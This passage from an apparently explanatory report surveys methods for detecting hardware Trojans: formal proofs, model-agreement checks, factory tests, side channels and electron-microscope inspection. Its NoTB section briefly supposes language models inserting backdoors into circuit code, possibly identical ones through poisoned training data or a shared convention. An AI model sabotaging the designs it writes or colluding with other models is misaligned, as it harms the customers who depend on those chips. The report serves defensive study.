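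The method connects two identical copies of the design to the same inputs and lets the registers in each copy start with any values. These starting values stand for every possible history, so the Trojan can be about to act in one copy and dormant in the other. The checker first tries to prove that all registers and outputs the inputs reach within one clock tick will agree in the two copies. It then assumes this and tries to prove the same for those reached one tick later, and so on. If a proof fails, the counterexample shows where the copies diverge. Registers that the inputs never reach go on a list for an engineer to examine, since a Trojan started by a timer might use only those.

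Duque Antón and colleagues tried this on 28 Trojans in encryption circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. Failed proofs exposed 27 of them, and the list exposed the other. Each proof took one to three seconds, and the clean versions passed after the researchers dealt with two false alarms. One Trojan leaks the key through the chip's power consumption after receiving four plaintexts in a fixed order. Comparing outputs would miss this leak, but the Trojan needs a register to create it, and the register's contents differed between the copies.

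Because the method is a proof, its value doesn't rest mainly on those 28 examples. It is limited by the kinds of circuit and Trojan it covers. A processor's results are supposed to depend on what it did before, so comparing two copies with different histories would raise many false alarms. The method also misses a Trojan that reacts only to the current input, because both copies then behave identically. Duque Antón and colleagues left out three benchmarks for this reason and refer readers to other methods for such Trojans.

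### Following secret data

Information-flow tracking checks whether secret data can reach places it shouldn't. It gives every wire a label, an extra bit that is 1 if the wire's value may depend on the secret. Suppose an AND gate has a secret input a and a public input b. If b is 0, the output is 0 whatever a is, so the output's label is 0. If b is 1, the output equals a, so its label is 1. A property checker then tries to prove that the label on a public output can never become 1. The checker covers all inputs, so it would find a leak that occurs for only one of them. The same technique can show whether an untrusted input can alter a protected register.

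Useful circuits, however, have to reveal something about their secrets. Ciphertext depends on the key, and whether the lock opens depends on the stored code. The customer has to declare these dependencies as exceptions, and a Trojan that leaks data through a permitted route will escape detection. Duque Antón and colleagues add that the approach relies on modelling particular kinds of payload and can't detect leaks through physical effects such as power consumption.

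Both kinds of check require the customer to do the proving. Proof-carrying hardware, which Love, Jin and Makris described in 2012, gives that work to the supplier. The customer and supplier agree on a list of security properties, and the supplier delivers the RTL with a formal proof that it satisfies them. The customer only has to run a proof checker, so the method works well with untrusted designers, including language models, but the proof covers only the agreed properties.

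### Logic that hardly ever matters

Other methods search for logic that looks like a Trojan, so nobody has to specify what the circuit must not do. A Trojan has to stay inactive during testing, so most of its logic rarely affects anything. Unused circuit identification (UCI), published in 2010, runs the customer's tests and flags the parts of the design that never affected an output. Poor tests leave a lot of legitimate logic unused, and UCI flags that too.

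FANCI (functional analysis for nearly-unused circuit identification), which researchers at Columbia University published in 2013, works without tests. For each wire, it estimates the "control value" of each input, which is the fraction of all input combinations for which flipping that input would change the wire's value. In the selector from the previous section, f = ab + (not a)c, flipping b changes f only when a is 1. This is true in four of the table's eight rows, so the control value of b is 1/2.

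A wide comparator gives far smaller control values. In a comparator that outputs 1 only if all three input bits are 1, flipping the first bit changes the output only when the other two are 1. This is true in two of the eight rows of the truth table, so the bit's control value is 1/4. With n inputs, the value is 1/2^(n−1). For a comparator that recognises one 128-bit code, each bit has a control value of 1/2^127, or about 6 × 10^-39. A table with 2^128 rows is too large to build, so FANCI samples a limited number of rows. It would almost certainly find none in which the bit matters, and would estimate the value as zero. FANCI then combines the values for all of a wire's inputs, for example by averaging them, and flags wires with very low scores.

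FANCI would therefore flag the comparator for the attacker's code in the lock. It would also flag the comparator for the legitimate code, because flipping a bit of the entered code changes the result only if the other 127 pairs of bits match, which again gives 1/2^127. An engineer still has to work out why each flagged comparator is there.

VeriTrust, also from 2013, looks for the inputs of a trigger. It identifies behaviour that the tests never exercised and flags inputs that the circuit would not need without that behaviour.

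In a 2013 contest, research groups from several continents built circuits with backdoors meant to get past FANCI (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014, *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*). FANCI's developers had about three days to analyse the entries, and spent about an hour on each interpreting the results by hand. They found every stealthy backdoor, including one triggered by a 66-bit code, but missed most of the backdoors that were often active, such as one that the reset signal switched on. FANCI is designed to ignore these, and Waksman and colleagues conclude that customers should combine it with ordinary testing.

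This contest is better evidence than a score on a fixed benchmark because the opponents knew the method and tried to beat it. However, the developers knew that every entry contained exactly one backdoor, so the contest is weak evidence of how they would have judged a clean design. They also ran out of time and only partly analysed some of the larger entries.

Researchers have also designed Trojans that evade UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Hardware Trojans Detection* (Haider, Jin and colleagues, 2014) presents one response, a method called HaTCh. It aims for a negligible chance of missing any Trojan in a large, mathematically defined class, rather than being tuned to known examples. HaTCh records which combinations of internal signals occur during testing, then adds circuitry that raises an alarm if the finished chip produces any other combination. A Trojan in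 the class is therefore either detected during testing or sets off the alarm when it activates. HaTCh requires extra circuitry, raises some false alarms when legitimate but rare events occur, and offers no such guarantee for Trojans outside the class.

### Detectors trained on examples

Given enough examples, machine learning can replace a hand-written rule with learned patterns. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to insert Trojans into about 4,000 clean Verilog designs, producing more than 17,000 designs with Trojans. The four kinds of Trojan change the circuit's function, leak information, disable the circuit or slow it down. A script removed telltale comments and variable names. A language model trained on RTL then converted each module and each line of code into a list of numbers, and a conventional classifier learned from these lists to separate clean code from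 Trojans.

Xiao and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of Trojans found. A perfect detector scores 1. They obtained 0.99 for detecting whether a module contains a Trojan, up to 0.84 for naming its type, and up to 0.89 for identifying its lines of code. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 0.96 on the detection task when they only showed it the code and asked whether it contained a Trojan.

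The make-up of the data makes these numbers less impressive. About 80% of the modules contained a Trojan, so a program that flagged every module would score 0.89. The results also imply that the best versions wrongly flagged roughly 4% of clean modules. If one module in a thousand had a Trojan, a customer would get about 40 false alarms for each real one. The line-level scores imply that Trojans made up about a quarter of all lines, in modules that averaged 111 lines, whereas a malicious designer could add a single line to a project with hundreds of thousands.

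This success probably would not carry over to a capable adversary. GPT-4.1 wrote all the Trojans used for training and testing, so the classifier may have partly learned how that model writes them. None of the Trojans was written to evade the detector. An adversary with a copy of the detector could keep revising a Trojan until it passed, and a language model can itself be trained to write flawed hardware code. A similar doubt applies to *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), which reports near-perfect scores for its method, LoRD, on a contest's hidden cases. The contest realistically required contestants to find Trojans in netlists without a clean reference, but its hidden cases don't test LoRD against an adversary who has studied it. A learned detector is still useful for deciding which code a person should read first, but its failure to flag anything is poor evidence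 that a design is clean.

### Agreement between independently trained models

A customer who uses AI to write RTL can cheaply generate many versions of a circuit and check whether they agree. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *NoTB*. They had four models from different developers (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3 Coder) write five circuits for each of 78 design tasks from an Nvidia benchmark. A commercial equivalence checker then compared the circuits in pairs and grouped those it proved equivalent for every sequence of inputs. NoTB accepts the largest group for each task if it contains circuits from enough of the models.

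Alvanaki and colleagues dropped eight tasks for technical reasons, leaving 70. They counted a group as correct if its circuits passed the benchmark's own tests, which NoTB did not use.

| Models required in the largest group | Tasks accepted | Correct | Precision | Share of tasks accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 18 | 95% | 27% |
| at least 3 | 23 | 20 | 87% | 33% |
| at least 2 | 34 | 29 | 85% | 49% |
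| any number | 70 | 44 | 63% | 100% |

The comparison method grouped the same circuits by whether they behaved alike in simulation, using tests written by a language model. When all four models agreed, precision ranged from 43% with tests by Claude to 84% with tests by Gemini or GPT-OSS. In one task, 4 faulty circuits were grouped with 16 correct ones because Claude's tests didn't include an input that would distinguish them. An equivalence proof doesn't have this weakness. But with only 19 accepted tasks, the true precision of NoTB could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%, so its advantage over the better simulations is not firmly established.

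NoTB leaves nearly three-quarters of the tasks undecided at its strictest setting. Vague specifications probably account for some of these, since two reasonable circuits are not equivalent if they differ in an unstated detail, such as delivering the answer one clock cycle later.

The method assumes that separately trained models rarely make the same mistake. Alvanaki and colleagues argue for this but don't measure it directly. When they leave out any one model and require the other three to agree, precision stays between 90 and 100%. This suggests that no single model is essential, but not that the models err independently. One of the 19 accepted groups was wrong even though all four models had contributed to it.

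Experience with human programmers is a reason for caution. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Language models have more in common than those programmers did, because they learn from much of the same public code and some train on text that other models wrote. They may well fill a gap in a specification in the same wrong way.

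NoTB's experiments did not include deliberate sabotage. If one model adds a backdoor and the others don't, its circuit is not equivalent to theirs and drops out of the group, even if the trigger is so rare that simulation would miss it. But if all the models add the same backdoor, their circuits are equivalent and NoTB accepts them. The models seem unlikely to add backdoors with the same trigger and payload by chance, but this could happen if somebody had planted the same example in all their training data, or if the models could communicate or had settled on a convention. Using models from different developers makes this harder to arrange, though nobody appears to have measured by how much.

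An equivalence check does not measure power consumption, so even a lone saboteur could add logic that leaks a key through it, and the sabotaged circuit would stay in the group. For an encryption circuit, the customer could look for such a leak by running the two-copy check of Duque Antón and colleagues on the circuit they choose from the group.

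## What can electrical tests of a finished chip reveal?

Proofs about the design files can't rule out a change at the foundry, but every finished chip already goes through a factory test. The test is meant to find accidental defects such as broken wires, and this largely determines which Trojans it can catch.

### How a factory test works

A factory can't try every input of a large chip, so test engineers start from a list of possible faults. Each fault in the classic list is a single wire stuck at 0 or 1, whatever the gate driving it outputs, so a circuit with n wires has only 2n such faults.

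In the selector from earlier, f = ab + (not a)c, the wire carrying ab might be stuck at 0. Detecting this fault requires inputs that would set the wire to 1 in a healthy circuit, which means a = 1 and b = 1. The other term is then 0, so a healthy circuit outputs 1 and the faulty one outputs 0. Software for automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) repeats this search for every fault on the list. It can use a SAT solver, as an equivalence checker does, because a test for a fault is an input for which the healthy and faulty circuits give different outputs.

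One test usually catches many faults. The selector has nine stretches of wire and therefore 18 possible faults, and four tests catch them all: 110, 001, 101 and 010, with inputs in the order a, b, c. Fault coverage is the share of the listed faults that the tests would reveal, which here is 100%. Engineers often leave off this list faults that no input can reveal, such as a stuck-at-0 fault on the redundant term bc that the synthesis tool added in the earlier example.

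Suppose a Trojan makes the output wrong only when all three inputs are 1. None of the four tests uses that combination, so the tampered selector passes with 100% coverage. The same happens in larger circuits. The ATPG software works from the customer's netlist, which doesn't contain the foundry's extra gates, so the coverage figure doesn't include them.

Registers make testing harder, because it may take many clock ticks to bring them to the values a test needs. A scan chain avoids this by connecting the registers in a line. In test mode, each register takes its next value from the one before it, so the tester can shift in any pattern, one bit per tick. The chip then runs normally for one tick, and the tester shifts out the results. In the lock, this lets the tester load both codes. About 130 patterns cover every stuck-at fault on the wires between the lock's gates: two in which all 128 pairs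 of bits match, and 128 in which exactly one pair differs. The chance that any of these patterns contains the attacker's extra code is negligible.

Some chips also have built-in self-test (BIST), a circuit that generates pseudo-random patterns, compresses the chip's responses into a short signature and compares it with the expected one. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee et al., 2025) lists its drawbacks as long test times, low coverage and patterns that nobody can update after manufacture. A malicious foundry could also easily defeat BIST by altering the circuit to report a pass every time. Newer systems from Amazon, Intel and Nvidia instead store scan patterns outside the chip and apply them during its working life.

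Even for accidental defects, coverage is an imperfect guide. Mitra and colleagues call stuck-at faults a grossly inaccurate model of real defects. They cite an estimate that, for one class of defect, over 90% of detections can't be explained by the 1s and 0s that the fault models require, which means the tests catch most of these defects by luck. Factories also use other fault models, such as models of signals that arrive too late, and run ordinary programs on the chip.

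### Searching for one value in 2^64

Suppose a Trojan activates only when a set of 64 wires carries one particular value. The wires can carry 2^64 values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A tester trying a billion per second would need about 585 years to try them all, and on average half as long to find the right one.

According to Mitra and colleagues, manufacturers often consider it impractical to spend more than several minutes testing each chip. Trying a billion values per second for five minutes gives about a 1 in 61 million chance of hitting the trigger. Testing a thousand chips in parallel would shorten the full search to seven months, but the attacker could cancel that gain by adding ten bits to the trigger. Trying every value of a 32-bit trigger would take only about four seconds on one chip.

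A wide trigger also needs little circuitry. Recognising a fixed 64-bit value takes about 63 two-input gates, or 0.014% of the cells in the smallest of the four chips that Puschner and colleagues examined.

### Tests aimed at rare signals

An attacker who wants to keep a trigger small has to build it from signals that rarely take certain values, or it would fire during testing. *MERO*, a 2009 method by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, targets these signals. The software simulates the customer's netlist with 100,000 random inputs and lists the wires that take one of their two values at most 20% of the time. It then goes through random inputs, flips their bits one at a time, and keeps each flip that gives more of the listed wires their rare values. It stops when every listed wire has taken its rare value at least 1,000 times.

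If each rare value occurs often, combinations of them should occur too. Suppose a trigger requires q independent wires to take their rare values at once, and each wire does so in a fifth of the tests. If the first wire takes its rare value 1,000 times, all q wires should do so together about 1,000 × (1/5)^(q−1) times. That is 200 times for two wires and 8 times for four, but 0.0005 times for ten. The method therefore suits triggers that depend on a few wires and has no realistic chance of activating a 64-bit one.

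Chakraborty and colleagues tested it in simulation on eight benchmark circuits with 1,010 to 6,500 wires, using randomly chosen Trojans. The table gives the average share of Trojans that activated and also produced a visible error.

| Tests | Trigger of 2 signals | Trigger of 4 signals |
|---|---|---|
| ATPG patterns for stuck-at faults | 58% | 13% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 88% | 72% |
| MERO, about 14,500 patterns on average | 94% | 83% |

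The 13% is the most important figure because it shows how poorly tests for manufacturing defects find even a four-signal Trojan. MERO's main advantage over random patterns is that it needs 85% fewer patterns. On one circuit, a multiplier, random patterns found 98% of the four-signal Trojans and MERO found 90%. The results probably overstate how well all three methods would work against a real attacker, who wouldn't choose the trigger at random and could make it depend on more signals. Chakraborty and colleagues also exclude analog triggers, which respond to physical quantities such as heat instead of logic values.

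Later methods search for the combinations directly. Yangdi Lyu and Prabhat Mishra's TARMAC groups rare values that can occur together, then uses a SAT solver to find an input that produces the whole group. In 2022 Vasudev Gohil and colleagues reported that DETERRENT, which uses reinforcement learning, needed 169 times fewer test patterns than earlier methods for similar or better coverage.

All of these methods need a trusted netlist, which the buyer of an off-the-shelf processor doesn't have. *COVERT* (2026) addresses this case by trying to trigger rare events inside the processor. It notes that existing detection methods require a clean reference design, access to the chip's design, or design changes that make checking easier.

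### Trojans that switch off during a test

Before a scan test, the tester sends the chip a signal that puts it into test mode. With about one extra gate, an attacker can connect this signal to the Trojan's trigger so that the Trojan stays off while the signal is on. Francis Wolff and colleagues made this point in a 2008 paper, which is summarised in the University of New Mexico lecture slides *HOST Hardware Trojans III ECE 525 Seminal Trojan Detection Method* (2017). They concluded that scan chains don't improve security against such an attacker, and that testers have to run the chip in its normal mode.

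bunnie argues that even trying every possible scan pattern wouldn't help, because the tester would still be trusting a circuit to test itself. An altered chip could contain hidden registers that keep track of the scan, and logic that supplies the correct answers until it ends. This logic takes up space, which is why bunnie wants to combine scan tests with infrared images that limit how many extra gates a chip could contain. Most users can't run scan tests at all, since manufacturers keep the details secret.

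Running the chip in its normal mode removes the test signal, but the Trojan can still delay its activation with a counter. A 45-bit counter that advances a billion times per second takes nearly ten hours to reach its end, far longer than a factory test. A customer therefore also needs a way to detect a Trojan that does not activate during the test.

### Fingerprints from power and delay

A dormant Trojan still has physical effects. Its gates leak a little current, and the gates in its trigger circuit may switch when their inputs change, even if the full trigger condition isn't met. The trigger circuit also adds an electrical load to the wires it reads, which slows their signals slightly. Engineers call such measurable effects side channels.

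*Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (Agrawal et al., 2007) proposed using electrical tests to fingerprint a chip design. The customer runs the same tests on a few chips, records their power consumption, and takes those chips apart to confirm they are clean. The recordings show how clean chips behave and how much they vary. The customer then compares the power consumption of all the other chips with these recordings.

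Each recording combines the design's typical power consumption, the chip's deviation from it due to process variation, measurement noise and, if there is a Trojan, the Trojan's contribution. Averaging n repeated recordings divides the random noise by √n but doesn't reduce process variation, because a given chip deviates in the same way every time. The problem is therefore to distinguish a Trojan's contribution from process variation.

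Agrawal et al. rely on process variation changing many measurements together. Suppose three clean chips draw 100, 104 and 96 units of current at one moment, and 50, 52 and 48 at another. A fourth chip draws 101 and then 52. Both numbers are within the normal range, but the chip is suspicious because on clean chips the second number is always half the first, so it should be about 50.5. Agrawal et al. compare many moments at once with a technique called Karhunen–Loève expansion, which finds the patterns in which clean chips vary most. The customer can then look for a Trojan in the remaining patterns, where clean chips hardly vary.

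In simulations, Agrawal et al. could detect Trojans roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the circuit around them. Jin and Makris write in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that the smallest Trojan Agrawal et al. tried occupied 0.01% of the circuit's area. If the total power of clean chips varies by ±5%, a Trojan that adds 0.01% to that power is 500 times smaller than the largest normal deviation. Jin and Makris judge that the method works when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is relatively low. Agrawal et al. expected that companies would have to design chips differently to make even smaller Trojans detectable in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors.

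Delay can be more sensitive than power, because a Trojan's effect is measured against one path through the chip instead of the whole chip. An extra gate on a path of 20 gates adds about 5% to its delay, however large the chip is. Jin and Makris simulated 990 clean copies of a small encryption circuit, equivalent to 3,147 gates, and varied the delays by up to 7.5% in either direction. They measured 10,432 delays per copy and reduced them to three numbers for each of the 64 outputs. For each output, they then drew the smallest convex shape that contained the clean copies. A chip that fell well outside at least one of the 64 shapes counted as suspicious.

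This method detected every Trojan that inserted a gate into an existing path, even though each occupied only 0.13% of the circuit. It worked less well on a counter that was about six times as large but only read a signal, because reading a signal delays it much less. The simulation seems to have given all gates of the same type on a chip the same deviation. On real silicon, even neighbouring gates of the same type differ, so these results are probably optimistic.

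UNM describes an experiment by Jim Aarestad and colleagues (2010) on 45 chips made in IBM's 65-nanometre process. The chips had transistors that could imitate a Trojan by drawing extra current at any of 4,000 places. The researchers measured the steady current at four supply contacts, since a Trojan affects the nearest contact most. They plotted the currents from pairs of contacts against each other, fitted a line to the clean measurements, and flagged any point more than three standard deviations away. Correcting for differences in resistance between chips let them detect more of the imitation Trojans. However, the imitations drew 8 to 62 microamperes, far more than a single idle gate leaks. The researchers also took the clean measurements from the same 45 chips by switching the imitations off, which no customer can do with a real Trojan.

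A third side channel is electromagnetic emission. A small probe above the chip picks up the fields from nearby currents, so it can measure one region at a time. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that instead transmits a radio signal at the chip and measures the reflection. Switching inside the chip changes its electrical impedance, which alters the reflected signal. The method is meant to reveal dormant Trojans from outside the case.

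### Attempts to do without golden chips

The methods of Agrawal et al. and of Jin and Makris both need golden chips. If the foundry put a Trojan in every chip, inspecting the few chips chosen as references should already reveal it. Fingerprinting is most useful when only some chips have the Trojan, because it extends the result of the inspection to chips the customer wants to keep.

Other methods take the reference from the design files. *LASCA*, from 2020, trains a neural network to relate the delays that design software predicts to those measured on the chip, so the network learns the effect of process variation. It found close to 90% of Trojans, but only in simulation. UNM describes a method by Dylan Ismari and colleagues (2016) that averages each path's delay over many real chips and compares the result with a single simulation. Averaging cancels out random variation but not the effect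 of a Trojan that is in every chip. If only one chip in a hundred has the Trojan, its effect on the average is a hundred times smaller, so an attacker who tampers with only a few chips would probably escape detection.

Researchers have also tried comparing one region of a chip with another, since process variation tends to affect both in a similar way. Several papers use electromagnetic measurements without any clean chip. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and its follow-up, *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026), deal with Trojans that are always active. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) deals with those that wait for a trigger. Its method groups the measurements into clusters by modelling them as a mixture of bell curves,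 and looks for anomalies in the clusters. According to the paper, most electromagnetic methods still rely on golden data or on labelled examples of Trojans.

There seems to be no public result from 2025 or 2026 in which power or electromagnetic measurements revealed an unknown, dormant Trojan of a few dozen gates in a large commercial chip. Until there is one, a customer shouldn't treat a normal measurement as evidence that a chip has no small Trojan. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes using electrical screening to pick out recycled, relabelled or counterfeit parts. These are easier to detect than a few added gates because they may differ from genuine parts throughout the chip.

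### Accidental defects that pass factory tests

Large data centres provide the best evidence of how much factory tests miss. Mitra and colleagues, writing from Google, estimate that about 5,000 in every million computing chips have manufacturing defects that the tests don't catch, whereas the industry expects 100 to 500. The estimate includes defects that only cause errors after some time in use.

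About 1,000 chips per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong result. Across 11 of Google's platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, without clear improvement in newer generations. Mitra and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because their tests also miss defects. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) and *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (2022) also put the rate at roughly one chip in a thousand. The 2022 paper contrasts this with the rate of one in a million that earlier studies had assumed for errors caused by radiation.

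The errors are intermittent. In Google's tests of processors known to cause silent corruption, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every seven weeks. A test lasting a few minutes would usually miss such a chip. Wrong results can also look normal. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulated stuck-at faults in one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, and only about 1% of the silent errors produced an infinite or undefined value that would be easy to notice.

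Vavelidou and colleagues show why a permanent fault can cause intermittent errors. They simulated a small processor in which the signal indicating that an operand was ready was stuck at 1. When the processor ran two identical multiplications in a row, the first started before its operand had arrived and used zero, while the second used the correct value. Their tool, ITHICA, repeats instructions within ordinary programs and compares the results. It detected 100 defective servers among more than 3,000 that were suspect or known to be defective, and its checks caught 39% more than comparing the programs' final outputs did. Only one of the defective servers they analysed reproduced its errors when they tested single instructions. The others needed longer sequences, and sometimes whole programs.

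A chip can also pass every test when new and develop a fault later. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's data centres. Testing before deployment had caught only 25% of the cases, and 40% appeared after about a year. They blame ageing, whereas Mitra and colleagues mostly see failures too early for normal wear to explain. The two groups studied different chips, and 23 is a small sample, but both found that testing a chip once is not enough. Meta (2025) retests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

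These defects escape even though nobody designed them to avoid the tests. The rates don't directly predict how many Trojans would escape, because many defects cause errors only at certain voltages or temperatures, while a digital Trojan can respond to its trigger every time. However, some methods that catch defects would fail against a Trojan. For example, data centres often compare a chip's results with another chip's, but the results could agree if the foundry put the same Trojan in both.

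A Trojan that went off by accident might not attract attention either, because the data centre would probably just replace the chip. Google sends less than 10% of its defective chips back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis, and the manufacturers couldn't reproduce the problem in 36% of those.

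## Can an electron microscope show that a chip matches its layout?

A microscope can reveal a Trojan that has never activated, because its extra gates are always in the silicon. If the foundry gave the lock a second code, a customer who photographs a finished chip should find a few hundred gates where the layout has only filler cells. However, the inspection destroys the chip, and it works only if cells with different functions look different.

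### From a sealed chip to a picture of every cell

A chip's transistors lie beneath a stack of wiring layers. To recover the complete circuit, a laboratory has to strip the layers one at a time, photograph each one and trace every wire. The result is a netlist, which an equivalence checker could compare with the customer's own. The equipment for this work costs millions of dollars, according to *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on recovering and analysing netlists.

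Checking only the cells takes much less effort, because the bottom layer is enough to identify them. Puschner and colleagues reached that layer from the back of the chip. They milled away silicon with a computer-controlled machine, etched it further with choline hydroxide, and put the chip in a scanning electron microscope (SEM). The silicon has to be thin because electrons can't penetrate a thick layer. Thinning it is delicate because a bare chip isn't flat and its curvature changes during polishing. In *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection*, Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues used a machine that tracks the curvature and adjusts as it polishes, so it can leave an even layer one or two thousandths of a millimetre thick.

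In the resulting images, bright dots mark the vias, small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wiring. Grey areas are insulation between transistors, and the dark background is silicon. Most types of standard cell have their own pattern of dots and grey areas.

The microscope can only photograph a tiny area at a time, so it takes thousands of pictures in a grid, each overlapping its neighbours by about 10%. In a step called stitching, software shifts neighbouring pictures until the overlapping strips match, then joins them.

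The software then aligns the stitched picture with the layout. A picture taken from the back is a mirror image, so the software has to flip it. Puschner and colleagues found that flipping, rotating and scaling weren't enough, because small stitching errors had made the picture slightly trapezoidal. They corrected this with a perspective transformation, which can also straighten a photograph of a page taken at an angle. The software could then use the layout's coordinates to cut out a picture of each cell.

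Where the layout has a filler cell, the software searches for vias, because a logic cell would have them. Where the layout has a logic cell, the software compares the picture of that cell with a reference picture of another cell of the same type from the same chip. If two cell types look too similar to tell apart this way, it compares only the vias.

Because the reference pictures come from the chip itself, the customer needs only the position, outline and type of each cell, which helps when the foundry doesn't share its full cell drawings. But the comparison would miss a change the foundry made to every copy of one cell type, because the copies would still match each other. It also doesn't cover the wiring above the cells. To check that the foundry connected the cells correctly, the laboratory would still have to strip and photograph the upper layers.

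### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four chips from successive generations of manufacturing, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning smaller transistors. One of the researchers, Thorben Moos, had designed the chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the group had both the layouts and the finished chips.

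Nobody could add a Trojan to the finished chips, so Moos instead altered the layouts so that they no longer quite matched the chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. He made ten changes at random positions in each chip's layout. Four made it look as if the factory had replaced a filler cell with a logic cell, and six as if it had replaced one logic cell with another. One slide from the researchers' talk reverses these two numbers, but the talk's results table and the record of the published data, Puschner, Moos and colleagues' *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, both give four and six.

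In total, Moos made 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, or about 0.001%. The colleagues who searched for the changes did not know what or where they were.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms for added cells | 0 | 0 | 4 | 17 |
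| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms for replaced cells | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The search found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. The search also raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells, and a person would have to check each one. Dirt caused some of them, because a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip.

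These are good results for detecting large Trojans, because the inspection only has to find one of the added gates. Even if it independently missed each gate half the time, the chance of missing all 63 gates of a 64-bit trigger would be about one in 10^19.

The results are less informative about small changes. With only six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the true miss rate for such cells could plausibly be from 12 to 88%. On the three older chips, all 18 were found, but the true miss rate could still be about 15%. Moos also chose the changes at random, whereas an attacker would look for replacements that are hard to see.

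### Cells that look alike

The three misses could have come from overly noisy images or from cells that look alike. A better microscope would solve only the first problem. Puschner and colleagues couldn't determine which it was, but they published their images and software, so others could try.

Such openness is rare in this field. Karadağ and colleagues found public data or tools for only 30 of the 187 papers they reviewed, and could reproduce the main results of only seven of those 30. The failures were due to missing materials and don't show that the results were wrong, but few outsiders have been able to check those results.

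In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues used the published images to measure how similar the cells are. They considered an attacker who can only swap a cell for another of the same width from the same library. The swap requires no unusual manufacturing step, and one person with access to the layout file could make it.

Their measure uses only the positions of the vias. For each type of cell, the software aligns 50 examples from the chip. It keeps the vias that appear in most of the examples, which removes dust and noise, and averages their positions to make a reference pattern. The researchers checked every pattern by eye and had to correct fewer than 10%.

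To compare two patterns, the software lays one over the other and counts the vias that coincide to within half the chip's minimum feature spacing. The similarity score is the share of all the vias in both patterns that coincide, so a score of 1 means a complete match. For example, two versions of an OR gate have 16 vias in total, and 12 of these coincide with a via in the other version, which gives a score of 0.75.

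Dorschel and colleagues also changed which cells count as suspicious. Puschner and colleagues had flagged cells that fitted their own type badly, so dirt in an image could cause a false alarm. The new method flags a cell only if it fits another type clearly better. A speck of dust usually makes a cell fit every type worse, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm.

Dorschel and colleagues used this method to find all 24 replaced cells, including the three the original search had missed. This was a weaker test than the original, because several of the researchers had worked on the first study and the answers were no longer secret. False alarms fell from 136 to 30 on the 90 nm chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip. But they rose from 11 to 16 on the 40 nm chip, and from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. The researchers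 claim an improvement on three of the four chips, but their table shows one on only two. They suggest using both methods together, since the methods fail for different reasons.

More importantly, some pairs of cells that Moos did not swap have matching via patterns but different functions. The 28 nm library has five such pairs. Four of them pair an inverter, which outputs the opposite of its input, with a buffer, which outputs its input unchanged. The fifth pairs an XOR gate with an XNOR gate, whose output is always the opposite. The 90 nm library has one such pair, also XOR and XNOR. The 40 nm library has one, which pairs a cell that always outputs 1 with a cell that always outputs 0. The 65 nm library has no perfect match, but its closest pairs score 0.97.

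Dorschel and colleagues simulated an attacker swapping similar cells. They took the ten most similar pairs in each library and compared every available picture of one cell with the reference pattern of the other. The method missed a very high share of the swaps for the five matching 28 nm pairs. It did much better from the sixth pair onwards, even though some of those patterns differ by a single via.

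Some different cells have the same via positions, so a sharper picture of the same layer wouldn't distinguish them by their vias. Dorschel and colleagues limit this claim to the published images and their own way of processing them. Some of the matching pairs differ slightly in other features, which might help to tell them apart. Photographing the lowest metal layer from the front would separate some similar cells, but probably not XOR from XNOR. Imaging that shows how the foundry chemically treated the silicon could separate others, though it would be expensive for a whole chip.

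The evidence that the problem grows as transistors shrink is weaker. The average similarity between cells was 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28 nm library. Dorschel and colleagues expect the trend to continue, but they examined only one library per generation, and the cells in another 28 nm library might be less similar.

### A processor with two or three swapped cells

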